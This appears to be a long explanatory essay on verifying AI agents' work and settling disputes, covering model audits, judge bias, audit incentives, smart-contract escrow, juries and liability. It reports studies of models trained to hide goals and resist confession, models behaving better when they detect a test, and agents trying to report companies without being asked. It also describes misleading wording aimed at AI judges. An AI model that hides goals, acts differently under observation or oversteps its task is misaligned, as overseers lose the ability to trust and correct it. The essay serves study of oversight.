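A file of labels or a log is evidence about one finished job, but someone who investigates a model has to predict how it will behave in later jobs, including in situations nobody has tried yet.

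### When is checking easier than doing the work?

Suppose the supplier's agent writes a program that sorts invoices by date. The verifier can run it on 1,000 invoices and use conventional code to check that no date is earlier than the one before it. The verifier doesn't need to understand the program to do this, even though writing it took some skill.

A badly designed test can approve bad work. For example, a program that deleted every invoice would pass a test that checks only whether the invoices are in order. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used AI models to look for faults in benchmarks, which are sets of automatically scored tasks used to compare agents. The best single model found 13 of 24 faults in BIXBench, a benchmark for biological data analysis, and five models together found 20. Auditing 50 tasks with all five cost less than $15 and took under 12 minutes. An audit of 200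 tasks from another benchmark, ProgramBench, found 114 likely faults. The maintainers confirmed some of them but had not ruled on the rest, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

Open-ended research is much harder to check. Suppose an agent reports that a shop is losing customers because its deliveries are slow. A verifier can check the quotations and redo the arithmetic, but no test shows whether the conclusion is right. The real cause may be a new competitor that the report never mentions. The verifier would have to think of that itself, which can take as much knowledge as writing the report.

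Labelling falls somewhere in between. Checking a label takes about as much computation as producing it, because the verifier has to read the document too. At the supplier's costs, checking all the labels would cost $9, and checking 20 would cost 18 cents. But if 2% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would include a mistake only 33% of the time, and the verifier would still have to recognise it.

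The supplier could reduce the work of checking by quoting the words that justify each label, such as "Payment due within 30 days". Ordinary code could confirm that the quotation is in the document, and the verifier would then read one line instead of five pages. But a contract can contain the same line, so the verifier should still read some documents in full.

### Reading a record of actions

Conventional code can check a log against exact rules, such as whether the agent contacted only approved addresses. A language model is more useful when the answer depends on context, such as whether a message misled a customer. Either way, the verifier can check only what the log contains, and a supplier that keeps its own log can leave actions out. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry would expose later changes to the log, but not actions the supplier never recorded.

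A verifier can also misread a complete log. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an auditing tool, describes an experiment in which AI agents working for fictional companies found apparent wrongdoing in the files. Some agents tried to report the company even when the files showed that its conduct was harmless. In one scenario, the company was dumping clean water into the ocean, but the files included messages about keeping this "under wraps". The researchers had not asked these agents to audit anything, but a verifier that reads logs could also mistake a suspicious tone for proof of misconduct.

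Petri uses a judge model to assess conversation records. The judge first collects quotations from a record, then bases its assessment on them. Anthropic found that the judge invented far fewer details when it worked this way. A buyer could also have conventional code check that every quotation appears in the record.

### Searching a model for planted faults

If an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can be sure whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore test an auditor by planting a fault in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents the company had tested this way.

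**The investigator** has to work out what is wrong with a model. It can chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools to examine what happens inside it. In the test, the model had learned to keep a goal secret. The investigator found the goal in 13% of attempts, and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. For comparison, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 75% of the time. But copies of one agent can share the same wrong guess, and pooling findings also requires recognising the right one.

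**The evaluation agent** tests for a fault that a researcher has already named. For flattery, for example, the agent designs a test, runs it and analyses the answers. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the planted behaviour from those without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

**The red-teaming agent** holds hundreds of conversations at once to provoke bad behaviour of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to review.

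These results suggest that testing for a known fault is much easier than discovering an unknown one, although the agents faced different tasks. A buyer who suspects that the supplier's model misfiles one company's invoices should therefore ask the verifier to check for that specific fault. Anthropic warns that planted faults may be unlike real ones. It also used the hidden-goal test while developing the investigator, so the investigator may do worse on a new problem.

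In *AuditBench*, a broader test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

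The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many different openings for a text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format, where it might reveal more. Two similar tools, which also had a second model write the prompts, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. These three techniques made almost no difference when the investigator wrote the prompts itself. A tool that altered the audited model's internal numbers to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. Even when a tool produced good evidence, the investigator sometimes ignored it or could not distinguish it from noise.

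How the models had learned their behaviour mattered at least as much as the tools. When they had learned it from documents describing it, the best tool led to the right answer more than 80% of the time. When they had learned it from examples, the tool helped much less, and the benefit largely disappeared if the researchers also used the stronger of their two methods for preventing confessions. A dishonest supplier could choose that combination, so a buyer who suspects deliberate fraud should give more weight to the lower success rates, though a better investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more.

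### What if the model recognises the test?

Petri automates most of an audit. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing any tool results. A judge model then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception. For the first release, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models. Five models served as auditors and judges in every pairing, which gave 2,775 sets of scores per tested model.

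The scores are not very stable. When the same judge scored the same conversation twice, the two scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so a small difference between two suppliers' scores may be noise. In about 10% of conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an auditor, also confused itself with the model it was testing.

The tested model may also notice that the user is not a real person. Petri's AI auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as human users and asked almost six times as many questions per message. A model that notices may behave better than it would with real customers.

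Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, made the old ones more realistic, and introduced a filter that prompts the auditor to rewrite implausible messages. Together, the filter and the revised scenarios reduced the rate at which Claude models noticed they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. However, the researchers adjusted the filter and scenarios using only cases in which a model stated its suspicion, and they had no firm evidence about unstated suspicions. The changes also made some opportunities to misbehave so inconspicuous that models overlooked them, and good behavior in those cases does not show that a model would resist an opportunity it noticed.

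Another approach is to test the agent under realistic conditions. Anthropic measured realism by how often an AI judge mistook a simulated record for a real one. Giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised that rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios that tempted coding agents to cheat on their tasks. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an extension that runs the tested agent inside its usual software. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* reports that combining this extension with repeated revision of the auditor's messages tripled the realism measure.

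*ANCHOR* (2026) presents auditors that play malicious users of command-line agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. It argues that other auditors refuse such roles or fail to provoke harmful behaviour, which makes the agents look safer than they are.

No audit of this kind covers everything. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, giving the investigator summaries of Petri conversations lowered its overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but changed which faults it found. It recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without the summaries, and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The tests used Petri's first version with its standard scenarios, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also cautions that such tests are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

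The labelling buyer can avoid much of the realism problem by using real documents. It could include 50 documents with known labels among the 1,000, paying 50 cents for labels it already has. If the supplier cannot tell which documents these are, it has to treat them like the rest. But the test would miss a fault that affects only one company's invoices unless some of the 50 came from that company.

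### Do AI judges favour their own kind?

An auditor that uses the same model as the supplier may be too lenient. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5, answered medical questions and ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models ranked it, by an average of 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Comparing judges' rankings of the same answer helps separate bias from quality, since a model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

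Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this, and knowing who wrote each answer did not explain it. Hiding the authors' names is therefore not enough, but it should still help. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten models from nine developers and found that authorship labels could bias judges in either direction.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges also favour models that resemble them. One of its judges, Google's Gemma 2 27B, assessed about 8,700 answers from each of nearly 40 models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines judges' preference for models from their own family and treats the choice of judge as part of the experiment. In the first Petri tests, Anthropic saw signs of this bias in GPT-5, which rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges rated them.

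*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that AI judges from 2026 are hardly affected by the order of the answers, a well-known weakness of earlier judges. But all five of the 2026 judges it tested were still sensitive to wordiness. Changes in emotional tone could also affect verdicts, and some rewritten answers changed the verdict of almost every judge. A supplier that found such a wording could use it against a whole panel of judges, who often share mistakes even without manipulation.

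When the supplier's answers are one-word labels, the buyer can avoid biases of style by having the verifier label each document before it sees the supplier's answer. Conventional code then compares the two labels. The verifier could still make the same mistake as the supplier, so it should at least use a different model. This comparison doesn't work for long reports, because two good reports on the same subject can differ in almost every sentence.

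### How many alarms are right?

A fairly accurate verifier can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose 2% of labelling jobs are bad, and the verifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 jobs, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad jobs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Good jobs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

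Only 18 of the 67 alarms are right, or 27%. The good jobs cause most of the alarms because there are so many more of them. In general, if b is the share of bad jobs, s the share of those that the verifier catches, and f the share of good jobs that it wrongly flags, the share of correct alarms is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 jobs are bad, and a verifier agent catches 18 of them but also flags 49 good jobs, or 5% of the good ones. Only 27% of the jobs it flags are bad. Catching every bad job would raise that share only to 29%, while reducing false alarms to 1% of good jobs would raise it to 65%. The verifier's approvals are much more reliable, since only two of the 933 jobs it passes are bad.

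The share of correct alarms falls further as deterrence reduces the number of bad jobs. If only 0.2% of jobs were bad, roughly the level at which a nine-cent check breaks even, fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct. If a smart contract refunded the buyer after every alarm, most of the refunds would then come from honest suppliers, who would lose an average of 50 cents per job, half their profit.

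A second check of the flagged jobs can help. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 87% of the jobs that fail both checks will be bad, but this falls to 40% if it repeats the first verdict half of the time. Having a person review all 67 alarms at $3 each would cost $201, or about $11 for every bad job found. That is more than the price of the job, although it may be worth paying if it deters other cheats.

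The benchmark audit pooled its five models so that any one of them could raise an alarm, which has the opposite effect. Five independent verifiers pooled this way, with the error rates in the example, would catch almost every bad job but also flag 23% of the good ones, and only about 8% of their alarms would be right. This works for finding possible faults that someone will check afterwards, but it is a poor basis for confiscating a deposit.

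A buyer needs to know how often a verifier flags good work, but published success rates may not include this. AuditBench, for example, tests only models with a planted fault. Its investigator also makes ten guesses about each model, so even a successful audit can include nine false accusations.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An accurate auditor may still have a reason to approve bad work. Under ERC-8004, the supplier's agent names the validator that checks its work, so a validator that wants more business has an incentive to be lenient. Human auditors often have the same incentive, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing it.

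Factories with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one could cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently made up readings instead of taking measurements. For one air pollutant, 7% of the audits reported a level above the legal limit, but independent measurements at the same factories found 59% above it.

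The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
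4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, and auditors in the new system still reported far too many readings just below the limit.

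Factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. Most of the change came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The estimate partly depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that the high readings were genuine.

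The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on one another. For example, higher pay alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and back-checks would be less effective if auditors could still attract customers by being lenient.

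According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a factory.

### Which parts would work for software?

Random assignment and central payment should be easy to copy. A marketplace for labelling could charge a fee on every job, pay verifiers from it, and choose a verifier at random after the supplier has delivered the labels. Checking 20 documents would cost 18 cents, and repeating a fifth of these checks would add less than 4 cents. The total of about 22 cents is about 22% of the supplier's $1 profit but only 2% of the price.

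Back-checks are cheap for software too, but they may be less informative. The engineering colleges measured the pollution themselves, so they did not depend on the auditor's opinion. If a back-checker uses the same model as the verifier, both may choose the same wrong label, and the marketplace would pay a bonus for the mistake. Some back-checks should therefore use documents that people have already labelled, or evidence such as the buyer's accounts.

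Random assignment also depends on a pool of separate auditors. Gujarat had a few dozen certified firms. Their staff needed relevant degrees, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports. Verifier accounts can cost almost nothing, so a supplier could secretly own 900 of the 1,000 accounts in a pool and get its own verifier 90% of the time. Deposits or verified identities could prevent this, and verifiers need a deposit anyway to discourage them from skipping the work.

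Changing who pays the verifier would not remove every bias. A judge model that favours its own family does so whoever pays, so the marketplace should exclude verifiers that use the supplier's model or a closely related one. Audit reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that, in the year before the experiment, had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the study. A marketplace has less power, since it can only withhold payment, take a deposit or exclude a supplier.

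Audits of AI models by their developers raise the same concerns. In 2026, Anthropic gave control of Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, May 2026). Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* explains that independence from any AI company should make the results more credible. The transfer helps keep the tool neutral, but a developer testing its own model can still choose which scenarios to run and which results to publish. The British government's AI Security Institute also uses Petri, and its tests provide a more independent check.

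Measures such as Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 still rely on outside auditors, as does the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed. These auditors can use AI agents to do more of the work. But a developer that can choose and pay its own auditor has the same influence over the result as a factory in Gujarat had before the reform.

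## Who decides when the parties disagree?

Suppose a verifier agent reports that 60 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. The supplier replies that either label would be reasonable for 40 of those documents, and asks for its $10. Somebody still has to decide who gets the money, because the verifier has only given an opinion.

### Money that waits for a condition

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. A smart contract can do the same for the labelling deal, without a lawyer or a bank:

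1. The buyer's agent pays $10 into the contract, and the supplier adds any deposit.
2. The supplier records a fingerprint of the labels and sends the buyer the file.
3. The buyer's agent has 24 hours to approve the work or complain.
4. If it approves or does nothing, the contract pays the supplier.
5. If it complains, the money stays where it is until someone whom both sides accepted in advance makes a decision.

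The supplier knows from the start that the buyer has the money, and the deadline protects the supplier from a buyer who takes the labels and disappears. The parties can skip the last step if a contract can check the condition in code, such as whether the file arrived on time or whether a proof of computation is valid.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which the agent must submit a proof before each action, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the action. The Airlock can hold a payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client, so the client cannot refuse to pay for finished work. The two sides still have to define "complete" in a formal language and trust whoever operates the Airlock.

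Agents may be able to write such agreements themselves. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* is an interview with Samuele Marro, who worked with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa on language-model agents that negotiate contracts and enforce them as smart contracts. Marro says agents can do in seconds what may take people months or years. He also says these enforcement systems "cannot be undermined", but that is true only if the code has no mistakes and can test what the parties care about.

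### Why better drafting does not close the gap

The buyer wants labels "of professional quality", which no program can test for. A dispute over one such term can hold up a lot of money. In June 2026, a $345 million market on an Iran peace deal went into dispute on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that the contract required a "permanent" peace, but the parties had reached only an interim agreement.

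Economists call an agreement that covers every possible situation a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can almost never write one. They cannot foresee everything, and covering what they do foresee takes time and money. Some facts cannot be described clearly or proved to whoever enforces the contract. The parties also sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge fill them when more is known. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

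The buyer could replace "professional quality" with something a program can test, such as correct labels on 48 of 50 hidden test documents, but the supplier could pass even if its model mislabelled every document of one rare kind. Paying for what is easy to measure can also worsen the work that isn't measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who argued for paying teachers a fixed salary because teachers paid by test scores would spend too much time preparing students for tests.

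Cheaper drafting would help with some of this. AEI, an American think tank, suggests that language models could greatly reduce the cost of drafting contracts and listing contingencies. But a clause about ambiguous documents does not settle whether a particular document is ambiguous. The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) also left out contingencies that they could have written in plain English, and got less value from their contracts than a simple rule-based negotiator did. They broke their contracts when it was convenient.

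People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker hired to carry boxes across a room. Her contract does not mention vases, but if somebody puts one in the way, she walks around it because she knows she would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A smart contract has no such terms to fall back on unless the parties name someone to interpret it.

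### Juries that vote with deposits

Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2018, lets the parties name a jury of strangers. It would handle the labelling dispute roughly as follows:

1. People who want to be jurors deposit Kleros's own tokens.
2. The software draws three of them at random. A larger deposit gives a better chance of selection, so splitting it among fifty accounts brings no advantage.
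3. The jurors read the evidence and vote to pay the supplier or refund the buyer.
4. The losing side can appeal by paying for a larger jury. Each new jury has twice as many members plus one, so the numbers go from three to seven to 15.
5. Jurors who voted for the option that finally won share the fees and some of the tokens of those who voted against it.

At $1 per juror, the first vote would cost $3 and two appeals another $22, more than twice the price of the job.

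UMA, which Polymarket uses, settles disputes by a vote of token holders rather than by drawing a jury. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it before a deadline. If somebody does, anyone who stakes UMA's tokens can vote, with more tokens giving more votes. DL News explains that voters in the minority pay a penalty and that votes stay secret until polling ends.

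Both systems reward voters for agreeing with the majority because the software cannot tell which answer is right. Each voter is supposed to choose the truth because they expect the others to choose it. This works well when the facts are clear. UMA has settled thousands of disputes without incident, according to DL News.

Rewarding jurors for voting with the majority works less well when they must judge "professional quality". Suppose a juror has read the documents carefully and thinks the buyer deserves a refund. She expects the other jurors to only glance at the documents, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will vote to pay the supplier. If jurors gain $1 for being in the majority and lose $1 for being in the minority, she earns 40 cents on average by voting for the supplier and loses 40 cents on average by voting honestly. She also wasted her time reading carefully, unless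 it helped her predict the vote.

### A bribe that costs nothing

The same reward lets someone take over a vote cheaply. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller. Suppose the supplier cheated, and five jurors each earn $1 for siding with the majority. The supplier promises $1.01 to every juror who votes "pay the supplier", but only if the majority votes for a refund. A juror then faces these payoffs:

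| | Juror votes "refund" | Juror votes "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "refund" | $1 | $1.01 |
| Most others vote "pay" | $0 | $1 |

In both rows, a juror earns more by voting "pay". If the other four jurors are evenly split, the juror earns the same either way. Selfish jurors therefore all vote "pay", and the supplier wins without owing any bribes. It only has to convince the jurors that it could pay them, for example by locking the money in a smart contract. At most two of the five jurors can vote "pay" and still lose, so having $2.02 available is enough to win a $10 dispute.

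Deposits make bribery harder. If jurors in the minority also lose $20, the bribe has to exceed $21, and the supplier has to show that it has more than $42. With 15 jurors, it would need more than $147. The supplier still pays nothing if the bribe succeeds, so deposits protect the vote only against attackers who cannot raise the money. Buterin's *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015) likewise argues that consensus systems in general resist attackers only up to a certain size.

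Buterin also considered rewarding jurors according to a later vote, as Kleros does when there is an appeal. The attacker would then have to corrupt the later votes too. But if jurors expected the attacker to win the last vote, they would have a reason to vote the attacker's way from the start.

Secret ballots do little to prevent bribery if the votes become public afterwards, as UMA's do, because the briber can then see whom to pay. Buterin did not conclude that such systems must fail in practice. Some jurors are honest whatever the payoffs, and an attacker who is not sure of winning might have to pay the bribes after all.

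### How UMA settled Polymarket's disputes

In Polymarket's 2025 disputes, some voters already had a lot of votes or money at stake, so such an elaborate bribe was unnecessary.

In March 2025, people had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. CoinDesk (2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although there was no official agreement. Anyone could propose an outcome by posting a $750 bond. UMA's voters confirmed "yes", and one large token holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that users had expected a different result but did not refund them, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

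A few months later, Polymarket had to settle the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" The Ukrainian president had worn a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt to a NATO summit, and more than $160 million depended on whether that was a suit, according to 404 Media. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to "yes" on 1 July, but somebody disputed the result. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records three votes, each with more than 92% of the voting power rejecting "yes". The market closed as "no" on 8 July, after $242 million of trading.

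Losing bettors blamed manipulation by large holders. Voters may instead have been following UMA's decision in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, which would be reasonable. The majority of more than 90% does not show which explanation is right. When voters are penalized for being in the minority, most will vote for the side they expect to win, so such a large majority is weaker evidence than it would be without the penalty.

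The voters' conflicts of interest are easier to document. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Mint, analysed about a year of votes up to spring 2026. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held over half the votes. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. A penalty cannot keep such a voter honest if the bet is much larger. The foundation that oversees UMA says it has never seen credible evidence of manipulation.

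One voter who regularly bet on disputes he was voting on defended the practice by arguing that voters with no money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. He may be right about those voters, but a bettor has a reason to research the arguments for his own side.

In August 2025, UMA's voters approved the year's main rule change, Poettcker's *UMIP-189* (2025), which let Polymarket restrict who could propose outcomes. To qualify, a proposer needed at least five proposals in the previous six months, 95% of them accurate. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that in the first month, incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. These are UMA's own figures, and they compare a single month with the month before. UMA also presumably judges accuracy by how its own process settled each market. Anyone could still dispute a proposal, and the same token holders still had the final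 vote, so a large holder would have just as much influence in another dispute like the one over the minerals deal.

By about May 2026, more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had gone into dispute that year, more than in all of 2025. Trading had also grown rapidly, and a spokeswoman said only 0.2% of contracts led to a vote. Polymarket sometimes has the final say, as it has occasionally overruled UMA. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes new smart contracts that can take outcomes from UMA, its competitor Chainlink or other sources. Polymarket planned to use them for new markets from 2 November 2026.

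### Panels of language models

Human jurors are slow and expensive for a $10 dispute. GenLayer, a blockchain platform, instead uses a panel of validators (the computers that run the blockchain), each connected to a different language model. According to DAIC Capital, one validator proposes a decision and at least four others vote on whether it is acceptable. Someone who disagrees can appeal, which brings in more validators. The parties write their agreement partly in ordinary language, and the panel can look up information on the web.

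GenLayer could therefore ask its panel whether the labels were of professional quality, and pay out the $10 based on the answer. It opened its first test network in June 2025 and announced a second in January 2026, according to The Agile Brand Guide.

A panel of models would need little time or money to settle a dispute, but its members may make the same mistakes, as models on such panels often do. The parties also write most of what the panel reads, so a supplier could test misleading wordings on the same models beforehand.

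It is hard to measure how accurate such panels are in disputed cases. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* describes a test of a language-model oracle on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes, all in markets with more than $100,000 of trading. If only 0.2% of these had gone to a vote, the test would have included about three seriously disputed outcomes, though large markets may cause more disputes than small ones. A model could therefore score very well overall and still be no help in a dispute like the one over Zelensky's jacket. The official outcome of a disputed market may also be wrong, so a model could lose points for a better answer. In a fairer test, experienced arbitrators would separately decide a few hundred disputes, and the panel would be compared with them only on the disputes where the arbitrators agreed with each other.

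### When people took over again

In two well-known cases, settlement by software depended on other institutions. The first involved The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on Ethereum, which raised about $150 million in 2016. Its code paid out money before it updated the investor's balance. In June of that year, an attacker withdrew repeatedly before the update and took 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million.

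The fund's published terms gave the code precedence over any description of it, so arguably the attacker had only used the contract as written. The code also held the withdrawn ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to write software that moved it into a refund contract for investors. Most of the network adopted the software in July, but a minority refused and continued the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic.

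In *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019), the legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues more broadly from such cases that smart contracts cannot escape human interpretation altogether. A program has a definite effect only because people agree on which software to run, and they can change their minds. The argument is convincing in principle, but it will not help the labelling buyer. People had a reason to rewrite a blockchain for The DAO, which held a large share of all the ether in existence, but they will not do so for a $10 dispute.

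The second case was a dispute over unpaid rent in Mexico. The landlord and tenant had agreed to arbitration, and the arbitrator referred the question to Kleros. The jurors sided with the landlord, the arbitrator put their decision into an ordinary award, and a Mexican court enforced it in 2021. The court was enforcing a human arbitrator's award, made under arbitration law, and it is much less certain that a court would enforce the jurors' vote on its own. Kleros's supporters still often cite the case as a sign that courts will accept its decisions.

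The arrangement is still promising for larger deals. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards. A cheap vote could decide most disputes, and the winner would go to court only if the money in escrow did not cover what the loser owed.

### What a court can do that a smart contract cannot

A court can compel evidence, but a Kleros juror sees only what the parties choose to submit. If the supplier says it ran the named model, a judge can order it to hand over its server logs and punish it for destroying them.

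**A court can award more than the deposit.** If a mislabelled contract causes the buyer to miss a cancellation deadline and lose $2,000, a court can order the supplier to pay from its other assets, whereas a smart contract can pay out only the money it holds. The court might find, though, that nobody could have foreseen a $2,000 loss from a $10 job. It can also order the supplier to delete confidential documents and stop using them.

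**It can protect people outside the deal.** The 1,000 documents may contain the medical details of patients who never agreed to share them. Even if both agents are satisfied and the escrow pays on time, the patients can complain to a court or a regulator.

**It can refuse to enforce an unfair term.** Courts may set aside contracts that one side obtained by fraud or threats, and terms that are grossly one-sided. They could also refuse to enforce the $76 deposit for a buyer who checks 5% of jobs. That deposit works because it is much larger than the loss from a single job, and American courts usually refuse to enforce a penalty out of proportion to the loss. A smart contract would take the $76 anyway, and the supplier would have to sue to get it back.

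### Is software settlement still worth having?

For the labelling deal, the realistic alternative to an imperfect vote is no remedy. A software panel could decide within minutes or hours and wouldn't need to know which country the supplier was in. Bushansky (2026), in *Smart Contracts*, goes further and argues that automatic, simultaneous exchange removes the opportunity for a breach, much as barter does. That is persuasive for swapping two digital coins, but exchanging money and labels simultaneously doesn't guarantee the quality of the labels, just as barter doesn't guarantee the quality of the goods.

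The panel does not have to be very accurate if the buyer puts up a small bond with each complaint. Suppose it is right with probability q. A dishonest buyer who received good labels can win back $10 with probability 1 − q, and otherwise loses a bond of b. False complaints do not pay if

qb ≥ (1 − q) × 10, or b ≥ 10(1 − q)/q

If the panel is right 85% of the time, a bond of $1.77 is enough. A buyer who was cheated would still gain $8.23 on average by complaining, before any fee for the panel. If the panel is right only 60% of the time, the bond has to be $6.67. These figures assume that the panel's mistakes are random. A buyer who found wording that reliably misled the panel could profit from false complaints.

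The sociologist Karen Levy raises a different objection in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (2017). She points out that people use contracts for more than enforcement. They leave some terms vague on purpose, include others they know no court would uphold, and overlook breaches to keep a good relationship. If a power cut made the labelling supplier an hour late, a human customer might let it pass, but a smart contract would take the deposit. The lawyer Max Raskin, whom Bushansky quotes, likewise wrote in 2017 that automatic enforcement reduces the flexibility people associate with contracts.

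Programmers can restore some of this flexibility by letting the buyer waive a penalty. In a deal between agents, though, the buyer's agent would have to decide when to be lenient, and a supplier could learn which excuses it accepts. Levy's objection applies mainly to people who expect to work together again. Two agents that make only one $10 deal have little relationship to protect.

### Who has to honour an agent's contract?

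If a dispute reaches a court, the court will normally treat the agent as a tool of whoever used it. In nearly every American state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The drafters wrote it in 1999 with much simpler software in mind. The United Nations' 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which is binding only in countries that adopt it, attributes an action by an automated system to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agree otherwise.

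Companies have found it difficult to avoid liability by blaming their software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The damages were only about C$650, so some ordinary tribunals handle quite small claims. A California law in force since January 2026 also prevents those who develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

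Disputes over mistakes are harder to settle. In 2017, a fault on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange caused a trading program to sell ether for about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to do so. To decide whether the seller had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote the program. That test made sense for a program that followed fixed rules, but a language model's developer usually cannot foresee a particular purchase, and its user may not know about it.

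Under an optional article in the United Nations' model law, the other side may not rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known this. If the buyer's agent had agreed to pay $10,000 for a $10 labelling job, the buyer would have a good argument under this article. It would help less if a misleading description had persuaded the agent to buy the $15 version, because the buyer had approved purchases of up to $15.

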